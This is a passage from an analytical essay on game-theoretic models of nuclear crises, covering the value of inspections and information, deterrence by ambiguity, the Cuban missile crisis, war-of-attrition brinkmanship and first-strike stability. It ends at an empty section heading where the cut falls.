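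Now suppose an inspector establishes A's type beyond doubt. B offers 70 to a strong A and 40 to a weak one, A accepts either way, and there is no war. B's expected payoff rises from 35 to 45. The extra 10 is the expected cost of the war avoided, a one-half chance of losses that total 20 across the two sides. A gains nothing from the inspection, since a strong A gets 70 whether it fights or settles. So even when openness would prevent a war, the state with the secret may need an inducement to admit inspectors.

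When $q$, the probability B assigns to A being strong, is above 0.6, B's ignorance does not cause a war, because B offers 70 and A accepts whether it is strong or weak. Revealing that A is weak would then prevent no war and would cut A's share from 70 to 40. The chance of war rises as $q$ approaches 0.6, because B is still hopeful enough to make the low offer even though A is more and more likely to refuse it. Above 0.6 the chance drops to zero, so it does not rise steadily with ignorance.

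An unreliable inspection can even cause a war that would not have happened without it. Suppose there are 100 cases with $q = 0.7$, so that 70 A's are strong and 30 are weak. Without an inspection, B always makes the safe offer and there is no war. Now suppose inspectors report weakness for 90 per cent of weak A's but also, mistakenly, for 30 per cent of strong ones. They will report weakness in 48 cases, and in 21 of those A will be strong. After such a report, B puts the chance that A is strong at 44 per cent and makes the low offer, which leads to war in those 21 cases.

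The same calculation shows why uncertainty about resolve is a harder problem than uncertainty about strength. Suppose A always wins with probability 0.8, but the war costs A either 10 or 40, depending on how much its government minds the losses. War is still worth either 70 or 40 to A, B's payoffs are the same as before, and the critical value is still 0.6. But both versions of A now have the same army, so B couldn't tell which one it faced even if an inspector counted every tank correctly.

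Raising the cost of war has the opposite effect. If A's strength is again uncertain and war costs each side 40 instead of 10, B risks the low offer only if $q$ is below about 0.27. If war costs more than 80, even a strong A would rather give up the whole prize than fight, so B's ignorance cannot cause a war. Nuclear war surely costs more than that, but governments with nuclear weapons do not surrender everything they own. They compete by running risks, so each must again guess at the other's resolve.

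### When uncertainty deters

If A is weak but B believes it is strong, A benefits from B's ignorance, and some governments try to create such ignorance on purpose. Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and the United States has long refused to promise that it would never use them first. Supporters of this *deliberate ambiguity* argue that an enemy who knows exactly what would provoke a nuclear attack can safely do anything short of it.

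Suppose a state has ten border towns and would retaliate for the loss of only three. If it announces which three, and the enemy believes it, the enemy can take the other seven without retaliation. If it says nothing, the enemy faces a 30 per cent chance of retaliation at every town. Silence protects all ten towns if a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter the enemy. If deterrence requires a 50 per cent chance, silence protects none of them, while a credible announcement would still protect three. Ambiguity therefore suits threats of catastrophe better than threats of a limited war.

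In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein threatening the "strongest possible response" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, but did not say what it would be. Privately, he had ruled out a nuclear response. Iraq did not use its chemical weapons, and Barnett (2001), in *What Deters?*, takes this restraint as evidence that nuclear weapons deter such attacks, while conceding that it is only one case. But in the same letter Bush warned Iraq not to destroy Kuwait's oil installations, and Iraqi forces still set hundreds of wells on fire.

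McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, thought that uncertainty would deter without anyone having to cultivate it. In a 1978 speech he called the balance of terror "very sturdy indeed", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Bundy Discusses Nuclear Weapons*. A few years later he named the idea *existential deterrence*, meaning that the mere existence of weapons that could retaliate is enough to deter. As Barnett summarises it, no attacker can be sure how reliable or accurate its own missiles are, how many enemy weapons will survive, or whether the enemy will launch on warning. Everyone is therefore convinced that at least one weapon would get through, and that even one would be too many. If Bundy was right, a state that loses access to treaty inspections loses very little deterrence, because the attacker's own doubts are what deter it.

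The strategist Lawrence Freedman called the argument "immensely seductive" because, on this view, it hardly matters how many weapons a state buys or where it aims them, as long as they are not vulnerable, provocative or prone to accidents. Some of Barnett's objections apply mainly to a plan by Admiral Stansfield Turner to store warheads hundreds of miles from their launchers, but two apply directly to Bundy's idea. Barnett argues that it offers nothing to allies, who need an enemy to believe that the United States would fight for them, and that it assumes everyone is as frightened as an American president would be. He points out that Germany and Japan fought on under devastating bombing, and that the new Soviet government gave up 34 per cent of its population and 54 per cent of its industry in the treaty of Brest-Litovsk in 1918.

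These comparisons seem weaker than Barnett makes them. Germany and Japan were already at war when they endured the bombing, and Lenin's government gave up the territory to get out of a war. None of them had accepted such losses in advance when deciding to start one. Zagare and Kilgour (2000) make a better historical objection in *Perfect Deterrence*, noting that just before the First World War, Norman Angell also argued that war had become too costly to be worth fighting. Wohlstetter objected, more practically, that even if ten bombs did arrive, modest civil defences might keep the damage tolerable. That was plausible for some targets in 1958, but it is hard to imagine a government relying on it.

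### Cuba, 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed three missile sites under construction in western Cuba. Analysts saw that they matched launch sites in the Soviet Union. Kennedy learned of the sites on 16 October and then blockaded the island. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

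The photographs established what missiles the Soviets had in Cuba, but not what they intended to do with them. The New York Review of Books notes that the missiles were useless for defending Cuba in battle but could be used either to attack the United States or to deter it from attacking. Kennedy and his advisers, to whom the Soviets had lied, concluded that the missiles were offensive.

The origins of the crisis fit Fearon's account well. Khrushchev had exaggerated Soviet nuclear strength, and Lebow and Stein call his threats and false claims the catalyst for Kennedy's decision to speed up the American build-up. That build-up, the missiles in Turkey and American assertions of superiority then made Soviet leaders more insecure and helped persuade Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba. The bluff backfired, and exposing it also backfired in a way, because the truth about the missile gap reassured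 Washington but alarmed Moscow. Glenn, an American air force colonel, thinks instead that deterrence failed because Kennedy had shown too little resolve. The two explanations imply opposite policies. The Soviet officials' testimony supports Lebow and Stein, though officials explaining a failed gamble have reasons to stress how threatened they felt.

Kennedy had the photographs, but there was much he didn't know. American intelligence estimated that there were around 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were about 42,000. These troops had roughly a hundred nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, many of them meant for use against an invasion. American planes had photographed some of the launchers, but nobody in Washington knew that the warheads had arrived. The US Navy also didn't know that each of the four Soviet submarines it was hunting carried a nuclear torpedo.

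For about 25 years, official and semi-official American accounts treated the Cuban missile crisis as Kennedy's finest hour, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, did not learn how many tactical warheads had been in Cuba until January 1992, at a meeting with Fidel Castro described in The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 55*.

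The Cuban missile crisis supports existential deterrence up to a point, because neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev needed an accurate count of the other's weapons to be afraid. The United States had many times more strategic weapons than the Soviet Union, yet Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, argue that Kennedy concluded at the moment of greatest danger that this superiority was of no use. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) finds that the feasibility of Soviet nuclear retaliation was crucial to the choices Kennedy's advisers made. Khrushchev did not know whether an invasion was coming, and Castro wrote to him that one was likely within 24 to 72 hours. According to Lebow and Stein, both leaders compromised because they feared war.

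But Khrushchev had feared nuclear war before he sent the missiles, and he sent them anyway. Schwartz and Derber say in *The Nuclear Seduction* (1989) that leaders on both sides seem to have understood throughout the Cold War that a nuclear war would probably devastate both societies, but were sometimes willing to risk it. The fear that Bundy relied on had not prevented the crisis, though it made both men look for a way out.

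The tactical warheads are a more serious problem for Bundy's view. Uncertainty about whether a Soviet missile might reach an American city made Kennedy careful. The warheads intended for use against an invasion could not make him careful, because he did not know they were in Cuba. On 27 October his military chiefs were still recommending air strikes followed by an invasion. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Kennedy's adviser Paul Nitze, judges that harsher American action would have led the Soviets to use nuclear weapons against US forces in Cuba. That may be too definite, since Moscow had ordered its commander there not to use nuclear weapons without permission, but he would still have had them available during an American invasion.

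If Khrushchev had told Kennedy about the warheads, an invasion would have looked far worse, which is an argument for disclosure. But he had kept the whole deployment secret to finish it before the Americans could react, and by late October Kennedy had little reason to believe anything Khrushchev said about Cuba. An independent inspection might have been more convincing, although it would also have shown American bombers what to hit.

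The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *The Extortionist's Doctrine* reports that McNamara later insisted that Kennedy and Khrushchev had both been rational and that luck had saved them. The submarine B-59 shows what he could have meant. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges around it to make it surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of this signal, but the crew apparently never received it. One officer later said, though others have disputed his account, that the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered the nuclear torpedo readied before another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him down. The destroyers' crews thought B-59 was an ordinary submarine, and neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew what was happening on board.

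## A model of escalation with more and less information

The Cuban missile crisis went on for days because neither leader gave way at once, and each extra day was another chance for something like the B-59 incident. Game theorists call this kind of contest a *war of attrition*. The longer it lasts, the worse off both sides are, and whoever holds out longer wins. In a nuclear crisis, they are worse off because the risk of disaster grows. Each government chooses how far to escalate before conceding, and disaster strikes at some level that neither knows in advance.

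Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *We Haven’t Got But One More Day*, modelled the Cuban missile crisis as a contest of this sort, with parameters drawn from historical accounts. They found that the probability of nuclear war reached as much as 60 per cent. This estimate depends on payoffs nobody can observe, such as how much Khrushchev minded backing down. These models are probably more useful for working out whether the danger rises or falls when something changes, including what the two governments know.

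### An auction in risk

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, works out how much risk a state would run in Schelling's kind of brinkmanship. Let $w$ be what it gains by prevailing, $s$ what it loses by backing down, and $d$ what it loses if the crisis gets out of control. Running a risk $r$ in order to win is worth $w(1-r) - dr$, and backing down is worth $-s$. The largest risk worth running is therefore

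$$R = \frac{w+s}{w+d}$$

Powell calls this the state's resolve. If winning is worth 5, backing down costs 5 and disaster costs 95, resolve is 10 per cent.

A crisis then works like an auction in which states bid risk. The higher bidder wins, but both states run the risk set by the lower bid, because the crisis ends when the lower bidder quits. If both know which of them is more resolute, the less resolute state gives way at the start, since it cannot win and would be running a risk for nothing. This holds even if neither knows exactly how resolute the other is. Crises happen only when each state thinks it may well be the more resolute one.

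The risk that states run can be much lower than their resolve. In Powell's main example, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent, because bidding more would improve its chances without guaranteeing a win. When Powell makes the opponent seem steadily more resolute, the danger first rises, because it becomes less clear which state has more resolve, and then falls once the opponent clearly has more.

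Learning more about a rival's resolve therefore does not always help. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that the more resolute state does not always prevail, and that reducing misperception may destabilise a crisis. The later model suggests how this could happen. A state that wrongly thinks its rival is much tougher will give way early, but if better intelligence persuades it that the two are about equal, it may decide to compete.

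O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, credits Powell with making Schelling's ideas mathematically rigorous, but doubts that governments could carry out such schemes. Evidence from the Cuban missile crisis suggests that they can, at least roughly. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who concluded that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded decision by either side, accepted some risk of it, and consciously used that risk to influence Soviet choices.

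### When each day becomes more dangerous

In 1986 the economist Barry Nalebuff showed that the risk the two sides run does not depend on how quickly escalation becomes dangerous. As Powell puts it, states care about risks, not time. Suppose each day of a confrontation carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster and a government is willing to hold out for ten days. It accepts a total risk of just under 10 per cent. If the daily risk doubles, the government gives up after five days instead, and the total risk is almost the same.

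Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, prove a matching result for the probability that a crisis ends peacefully. It implies that a hotline or tighter control over launch orders might make each day of a crisis safer but leave the whole crisis as dangerous as before, because leaders would let it go on for longer. Sorokin and Winter acknowledge that such safety measures may help in ways their model leaves out, for instance by making a disaster less destructive.

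### Not knowing what winning is worth

Sorokin and Winter mainly study a government's uncertainty about how much it would gain by prevailing, which most work on crises overlooks. A disputed strait, for example, might bring it trade and prestige, or years of expensive policing. They ask what happens if both governments judge this gain more accurately, without becoming more optimistic on average.

The payoffs in their model are simple:

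- a party that concedes first gets 1;
- its opponent gets $1+\theta$, where $\theta$ is the opponent's benefit from prevailing;
- if disaster comes before anyone concedes, both get 0.

A $\theta$ of 0.5 means that winning is better than conceding by half as much as conceding is better than disaster. Before the crisis, each party privately receives some information about its own $\theta$ and forms an estimate, $x$. The two estimates are independent, and each party knows only the probability distribution of the other's estimate. $F(x)$ is the probability that an estimate is $x$ or less, and $f(x)$ is the corresponding density.

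To compare crises that become dangerous at different speeds, Sorokin and Winter measure escalation by accumulated hazard. At hazard level $b$, the chance that disaster has already happened is $1 - e^{-b}$, which is about 9.5 per cent at $b = 0.1$. Let $b(x)$ be the hazard level at which a party with estimate $x$ concedes.

Suppose a party has reached that level and considers holding out a little longer. Its opponent might concede in the meantime. Since an opponent with an estimate below $x$ would already have conceded, the chance of this is $f(x)/(1-F(x))$ for each unit of $x$, and the party would gain $x$. Against this it must set the added hazard, $b'(x)$, times the safe payoff of 1 that it would lose in a disaster. In equilibrium the two balance:

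$$b'(x) = \frac{x\,f(x)}{1-F(x)}$$

The speed at which physical escalation turns into danger appears nowhere in this condition, which is why it makes no difference to the outcome.

The party with the lower estimate concedes first. The lower of two independent estimates has density $2f(x)(1-F(x))$, so the probability that somebody concedes before disaster, which Sorokin and Winter call the probability of peace, is

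$$P = 2\int f(x)\,(1-F(x))\,e^{-b(x)}\,dx$$

Wars of attrition can also have lopsided equilibria, in which identical parties behave differently. Sorokin and Winter rule these out by assuming each party has a small chance of being a type that never concedes, then letting that chance shrink to zero. The formula describes the equilibrium that remains.

### From 0.800 to 0.873

Now suppose that each party's true benefit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

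If neither party has any further information, both estimate their benefit θ at one half. Because their estimates are equal, the rule that the keener party holds out longer does not determine who concedes first, and each concedes at a random moment. For a party to be willing to wait, its opponent must concede at a rate of $1/\theta$ per unit of hazard, which is 2 here. Together they concede at a rate of 4, while disaster arrives at a rate of 1, so the probability that a concession comes first and peace is kept is 0.800. For any shared estimate $\theta$, the probability of peace is $2/(2+\theta)$.

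If each party learns its own benefit exactly, then $f(x) = 1$ and $F(x) = x$. The equilibrium condition becomes $b'(x) = x/(1-x)$, and integrating from zero gives

$$b(x) = -x - \ln(1-x), \qquad e^{-b(x)} = (1-x)e^{x}$$

Putting this into the formula for peace,

$$P = 2\int_0^1 (1-x)^2 e^x\,dx = 2(2e-5) = 4e-10 \approx 0.873$$

The chance of disaster falls from 20 per cent to just under 13.

A party with a benefit of 0.2 concedes when the accumulated risk reaches about 2 per cent, one with 0.5 concedes at about 18 per cent, and one with 0.9 holds out until about 75 per cent. By Powell's formula, the party with 0.9 would accept a risk of at most 47 per cent in exchange for a guaranteed win. Holding out until 75 per cent can still be rational, because the party no longer has to count the risk it has already survived, and only one opponent in ten would hold out that long.

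Information helps mainly because the crisis ends as soon as either side gives up. It lowers the smaller of the two estimates from a constant one half to an average of one third, and the average hazard level at which the first side plans to concede falls from 1/4 to 1/6, even though each side taken separately plans to bear as much hazard on average as before.

This argument isn't a proof, because a party that learns it has a great deal to gain will hold out longer, and its opponent will adjust. To show which effect is larger, Sorokin and Winter recalculate the equilibrium as they move gradually from the less informed case to the better informed one, and find that the probability of peace rises throughout. The theorem covers any improvement in information that spreads out both parties' estimates equally without changing their average. Both parties also do better. In this example, each one's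 expected payoff rises from 1, which is no more than it would get by conceding immediately, to about 1.155.

The effect is larger when there is more to win:

| Benefits range from 0 to | Peace, no information | Peace, full information | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.873 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.792 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.286 | 0.533 | 87% |

It is hard to think of a nuclear dispute that resembles the last row, because winning would have to improve on conceding by up to ten times as much as conceding improves on disaster. If disaster is a hundred times as bad as the average prize is good, benefits range from 0 to 0.02. Under the same formulas, the chance of disaster is then about 0.50 per cent without information and 0.33 per cent with it. Information still lowers the chance of disaster by about a third, but in a single crisis this is a reduction of less than two chances in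 a thousand.

### Why higher stakes work the other way

Better information raises some of a party's estimates and lowers others, while higher stakes raise all of them. With higher stakes, every party, including the one that concedes first, is willing to accept more risk before conceding, and peace becomes less likely.

Sorokin and Winter illustrate the effect of higher stakes by changing the distribution of benefits from $F(x) = x$ to $F(x) = x^2$, which makes low values rarer and raises the average from 1/2 to 2/3. The probability of peace falls from 0.873 to 0.805. Each party's expected payoff also falls, from 1.155 to 1.120, although each has more to win. They suggest that sanctioning or refusing to recognise gains taken by force could reduce the stakes, but they admit that this would be hard to arrange.

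Making disaster less terrible can have the same effect as enlarging the prize, and Powell applies this to missile defence. In the earlier numerical example, a system that halved the harm from a disaster would raise a state's resolve from 10 to 19 per cent. Powell considers the United States facing a small nuclear state that is probably the more resolute of the two. Moderately good defences lead Washington to press harder and make it less clear who will give way, so the chance of a nuclear weapon hitting the United States rises, even though nobody in the model overestimates the defences. The chance falls again only when the defences are very good.

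### Misjudging the danger itself

Nalebuff's result and Sorokin and Winter's version of it depend on both sides knowing how fast the danger grows. If they don't know, they cannot shorten the crisis to compensate. Kennedy was in this position when he considered invading Cuba without knowing about the tactical warheads.

Suppose, in the uniform example, that both parties know their own benefits exactly, but danger builds up twice as fast as either believes. They concede at the same *apparent* hazard $b$, but their chance of surviving to that point is $e^{-2b}$ instead of $e^{-b}$. The probability of peace drops from 0.873 to 0.792, slightly below the 0.800 they would have if they knew nothing about their own stakes but judged the danger correctly.

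This suggests that inspections might prevent war by showing leaders how dangerous a crisis would be. But by the same reasoning, leaders who overestimate the danger give up sooner than they need to, so correcting their mistake would make disaster more likely.

### When only one side learns or forgets

Sorokin and Winter prove that when two equally informed parties face each other and one loses a little information about its own stakes, peace becomes less likely. For very small losses, the probability of peace falls half as much as it would if both had lost the same information.

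When the parties are unequally informed, a small improvement in one side's information can make peace less likely. In Sorokin and Winter's example, one party knows its benefit exactly, while the other knows so little that its estimates all cluster around one half. The probability of peace is about 0.99999, compared with 0.873 when both are fully informed. The poorly informed party gives in at very low levels of risk against most opponents, so the crisis usually ends before much can go wrong. If it learned its true benefit, it would sometimes have reason to fight on.

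Peace in this model means only that one side conceded in time, and that side may have given up something it cared about. Sorokin and Winter make no claim about whether one-sided information leaves either party better off. They also have not proved that a large one-sided improvement in information, starting from equality, can never lower the probability of peace, though their numerical searches found no case where it does.

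### Stakes are not missiles

The theorem does not by itself show that ending arms-control inspections is dangerous. It concerns each party's private information about what it would gain by prevailing. Because the two parties' benefits are independent, a party learns nothing about its opponent from this information. An aircraft photographing a Russian bomber base collects information about Russian forces, which the theorem does not cover. Sorokin and Winter distinguish their result from Fearon's argument, in which wars come from governments misjudging one another. They add that their result is not an argument against deliberate ambiguity.

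A photograph can change a government's view of its own stakes. Kennedy learned from the U-2 pictures that more was at stake in Cuba than he had thought. The missiles raised Washington's stakes because they threatened it, and they were valuable to Moscow for much the same reason, so the two sides' stakes were linked. Sorokin and Winter make no claim about cases like this, where even finding the equilibrium is much harder.

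Standard models of brinkmanship are poorly suited to questions about military forces. In a later paper, Powell observes that military strength plays almost no role in these models, largely because theorists' assumptions exclude it. Powell's revised model lets a challenger choose how much military power to use, with more power bringing more risk. The challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve.

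O'Neill describes a 1988 model by Joel Sobel that comes closer to the question of inspections. Two aggressive governments each know their own military strength and can reveal it in a way the other can verify. Each then decides whether to attack or take a defensive position, and the larger force wins any war. The strongest governments reveal their strength to avoid being underestimated. Those slightly weaker must then do the same, or their rivals will assume they are weaker still, and this continues until every government has revealed its strength. For some payoffs, both governments would have been better off if neither had revealed its strength, because the stronger one attacks once it knows that it is stronger.

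## Crisis stability and the incentive to strike first

In a war of attrition, disaster happens by chance, but a government can also start a nuclear war deliberately without wanting one. It only has to conclude that an attack is probably coming and that striking second would be worse than striking first.

### Crisis stability and its relatives

Crisis stability means that neither side has reason to strike first out of fear of being struck. It is narrower than deterrence. If a state attacks because it expects to gain, deterrence has failed, but crisis stability in this strict sense has not. Glasser uses the term more broadly in *Nuclear pre-emption and crisis stability, 1985-1990*, where crisis instability means that there are incentives to strike first in a crisis, and notes that there is more than one type.

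Arms-race stability means that neither side has reason to build up its forces out of fear of the other's build-up. It doesn't always accompany crisis stability, because a build-up can make a crisis safer. Schelling imagined a state that needs about 100 missiles left after a first strike to retaliate, and assumed that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target.

| Defender's missiles | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker needs |
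|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1/2 | 200 |
| 400 | 3/4 | 800 |
| 800 | 7/8 | 2,400 |

An attacker needs 200 missiles to threaten a force of 200, but 2,400 to threaten a force of 800. Hidden missiles would also matter less if both sides had many missiles. Schelling did not think this simplified duel made a strong case for arms races. The case weakened further when missiles began to carry several warheads, since one missile could then destroy several others on the ground.

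"Strategic stability" is a much vaguer term than "crisis stability". *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin 2026, Texas National Security Review) finds that nobody has ever settled on a definition. Most uses relate to mutual vulnerability, in which neither side can escape retaliation by attacking first, but it is unclear how this relates to crises. Mutual vulnerability might calm both sides and prevent crises, or it might make them feel safe enough to start smaller conflicts, which strategists call the stability–instability paradox.

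### A game of waiting and striking

Suppose two nuclear powers, A and B, are in a severe crisis, and each must decide whether to strike without knowing the other's decision. The payoffs below are amounts, with A's listed first.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −20 |
| **A strikes** | −20, −100 | −80, −80 |

Peace is the best outcome for both governments. A government that strikes first loses 20 even if the attack goes well, because the victim retaliates with its surviving weapons. The victim loses 100. If both launch first strikes, each loses 80.

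Let $p$ be the probability that A assigns to B's striking. A's expected payoffs are

$$\text{wait: } -100p \qquad\qquad \text{strike: } -80p - 20(1-p) = -20 - 60p$$

and they are equal when $p$ is one half. If A thinks an attack is more likely than not, it should strike, although it would have preferred peace to even the most successful strike.

Schelling gives a rule that produces the same threshold by comparing two mistakes. If A strikes when B would have waited, the mistake costs A 20. If A waits when B strikes, that also costs A 20, the difference between −100 and −80. Striking pays when

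$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{\text{cost of striking by mistake}}{\text{cost of waiting by mistake}}$$

Now suppose A moves some of its missiles onto submarines, reducing its loss from a first strike to 90. Waiting by mistake then adds only 10 to A's loss, and the threshold rises to two thirds. If A's forces are so safe that it would lose only 80 in a first strike, A loses nothing by waiting even when B attacks, so it never does better by striking, whatever it believes about B.

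B can also raise A's threshold by protecting its own forces. If A would then lose 60 instead of 20 by striking first, the threshold rises from one half to three quarters. As with Schelling's gunmen, this makes A safer too.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, drew up a similar table and called the threshold the "critical risk". He assumed that a state that strikes always gets the strike-first outcome, even if its opponent has also decided to attack. With the payoffs above, this assumption lowers the threshold from 50 to 20 per cent. The right figure depends on whether a pre-emptive strike would arrive in time, which a government in a crisis might not know.

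Ellsberg used the table to criticise a proposal to put exposed, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. A Soviet first strike would destroy most of them on the ground, so they would add little to American retaliation but a great deal to an American first strike. They could therefore weaken deterrence even though the Soviet Union would face more weapons. If the missiles raised the Soviet loss from suffering a first strike from 100 to 120 and changed nothing else, the Soviet threshold would fall from one half to one third. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey were weapons of this kind.

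### The value of knowing

Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to strike or wait, and could find out for certain which it will do. A would strike in the first case and wait in the second, for an average payoff of −40. The gain from knowing depends on how vulnerable A's forces are:

| A's loss if B strikes while A waits | Threshold for striking | A's best payoff without knowing | Gain from knowing |
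|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/2 | −50 | 10 |
| 90 | 2/3 | −45 | 5 |
| 80 | Striking never pays | −40 | 0 |

Knowledge of the rival's intentions, and small errors in that knowledge, matter most to a state with vulnerable forces and not at all to one whose forces are completely safe. If a government's estimates of $p$ during a crisis are spread evenly between 20 and 60 per cent, a quarter of them are above one half, but none are above two thirds. So the departure of inspectors should affect crisis stability more between two states with exposed bombers than between two states that rely on undetectable submarines.

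More information can also make A more likely to strike. When $p$ is 20 per cent, A waits if it learns nothing more, so better information can change its decision only by leading it to strike. Perfect information starts no new wars, because A then strikes only when B is attacking anyway. But if an ambiguous photograph raises A's estimate from 20 per cent to 55, A may start a war that B never intended.

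### Can fear feed on itself?

A's estimate of $p$ depends partly on what it thinks B expects A to do. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asks whether a little suspicion on each side can grow through this process until both have reason to attack. His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence, or thinks that the other thinks the same of him.

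Schelling found that suspicion does not grow in this way between two players who calculate and then decide. He gave each player a known probability of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality or by mistake. Suppose that probability is 20 per cent for each side in the game above. Each government then expects −20 from waiting and −32 from striking, so it decides to wait. Each can also see that the other has reached the same conclusion, so its estimate of the risk of attack stays at 20 per cent.

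If one side's probability of striking rises to 60 per cent, the other side decides to strike in self-defence. The first side foresees this and decides to strike too, so war is certain. Fear therefore either adds nothing to the risk of war or raises it to 100 per cent.

This result depends on Schelling's assumption that players who can see that peace is best for both will choose it. The assumption is needed because the game has two Nash equilibria in which neither side randomises, one in which both wait and one in which both strike because each expects the other to. Schelling thought the assumption modest, but conceded that it was questionable if peace was only slightly better than a successful surprise attack.

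Fear can compound if each side becomes gradually more likely to attack as its fear grows. A nervous householder is more likely to fire, which makes the burglar more nervous and more likely to fire too. Governments can do something similar without panicking. A government that fears an attack may set its warning system to react to weaker evidence, which makes it less likely to miss an attack but more likely to launch one by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and does the same.

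Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 1 per cent plus a fraction $k$ of the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at $1/(1-k)$ per cent. When $k$ is one half, the risk doubles to 2 per cent, and when $k$ is 0.9 it reaches 10 per cent. If $k$ is 1 or more, the risk keeps climbing without settling.

Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, argues that the idea of stable deterrence came from Keynesian models and not from game theory. Schelling had trained as a Keynesian economist in the 1940s, building models in which one person's spending becomes another's income, so a small change multiplies. According to Wilson, strategists such as Wohlstetter then used the idea of stable deterrence to justify policies they already favoured. That history doesn't show that it is wrong. If stability depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other, two rational governments can still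 have an unstable relationship.

Two states can end up with more risk than either wants, because each government sets its warning system to suit itself and ignores the danger it creates for the other. In Schelling's model, two similar states would both be better off if they agreed to react less quickly. If their warning systems had to be identical, they would do best with none.

### The option of backing down

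A government in a crisis usually has a third choice: to give way. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, reconsiders the usual argument that a first strike may seem the least bad option once war looks likely enough, despite the terrible retaliation that would follow. He identifies four general conditions under which a crisis is completely stable even though there is an advantage to striking first.

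In the game above, the option to back down can remove the incentive to strike first. Suppose A can end the crisis by conceding, for a payoff of $-c$, and that B then has no reason to attack and doesn't. When $p$ is one half, waiting and striking are both worth −50. At lower values of $p$, waiting is better than striking. At higher values, striking is worth less than −50. So if $c$ is less than 50, striking is never A's best choice, whatever A believes. If the same is true of B, each can see that the other has no reason to strike first out of fear, so neither has to concede out of fear of a first strike.

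An advantage to striking first therefore makes a crisis unstable only if retreat is also very damaging or impossible. If A would lose 60 by conceding, striking is its best choice when $p$ is between one half and two thirds, and conceding is best when $p$ is higher.

Stability is harder to guarantee with more nuclear powers. A crisis among $M$ powers is completely stable when the threshold for striking is above $(M-1)/M$, which is two thirds for three powers and three quarters for four. This is a sufficient condition, so a crisis that fails to meet it may still be stable.

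The argument's weak point is its assumption that conceding ends the danger. B might not believe the concession, or might hear of it too late. A's leaders might also fear that conceding would encourage an attack, or B might be demanding the end of their regime. In October 1962 Khrushchev could retreat because doing so left the Soviet Union intact and he had time to arrange it.

### Measures against surprise attack

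Schelling thought that enemies should work together to make a first strike less attractive. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) points out that an advantage to striking first makes war more likely even if both sides have it. Each side might therefore gain by giving up some of its ability to launch a surprise attack if the other did the same. They would not need to trust each other. Schelling notes that ancient despots who hated each other exchanged hostages, drank from the same glass and even exchanged spies so that each would receive authentic information.

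These measures are meant to protect retaliatory weapons, so they can conflict with ordinary disarmament. A weapon that can destroy a city but not a missile silo gives its owner no reason to strike first, however horrible it is. By this reasoning, states should first give up weapons that are easy to destroy or especially good at destroying the enemy's forces. Schelling suggested that the US Navy should search hard for ways of detecting submarines while hoping that none existed.

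He also proposed keeping each side's missiles far from the other's, which would make them less accurate, and agreeing on rules for air traffic near the North Pole. He was less hopeful about inspection on its own. President Eisenhower had proposed in 1955 that the two sides photograph each other's territory from the air, but by 1960 missiles and submarines had greatly reduced the visible preparations for an attack. Inspectors would have to report suspicious activity within hours, and eventually within minutes, without raising too many false alarms.

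They might also learn too much. Hurricane winds once immobilised a large proportion of America's B-36 bombers, then its main retaliatory force. Schelling thought it far better for an enemy to know that such things sometimes happened than to know exactly when one had. Even a correct warning is of limited use if the threatened government has no good way to respond. It can put more bombers in the air, but they have to land eventually, and an attacker may wait until the crews are tired. The government might then have only a few days to negotiate before it had to stand down or strike.

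Inspection can also help a government prove that it is not attacking. An attacker will try to hide its preparations, but if both sides are frightened by mistake, each wants to show the other the truth. They need positive evidence immediately and cannot recruit inspectors or agree on procedures during the crisis, so Schelling recommended giving inspection systems more capacity than their ordinary work required. For example, the equipment and locations of inspectors monitoring a nuclear test ban should also make them useful in a military emergency.

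The best reason to think that ending a treaty could make a crisis more dangerous, even if satellites collect most of the same facts, is probably the loss of on-site inspections. A government could still park its bombers where satellites will see them, but the worried side could no longer send inspectors to the places it chooses. The loss would be much smaller if the treaty had allowed only a few scheduled visits a year instead of inspections at short notice.

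Schelling thought that states could sometimes restrain themselves without a treaty. When he wrote the essay, the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons without a formal agreement, partly because each expected the other to resume if it did. Their bombers also seemed to stay behind lines the two governments had never formally negotiated. The behaviour an agreement required therefore need not end when the agreement does. But tacit limits have to be simple and easy to recognise, so a ban on all tests is easier to maintain tacitly than a detailed limit on warheads. Schelling also warned that technical judgements quickly go out of date. A satellite that both sides welcome for the warning it gives may look like an aid to targeting a year later.

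### Pearl Harbor and Berlin

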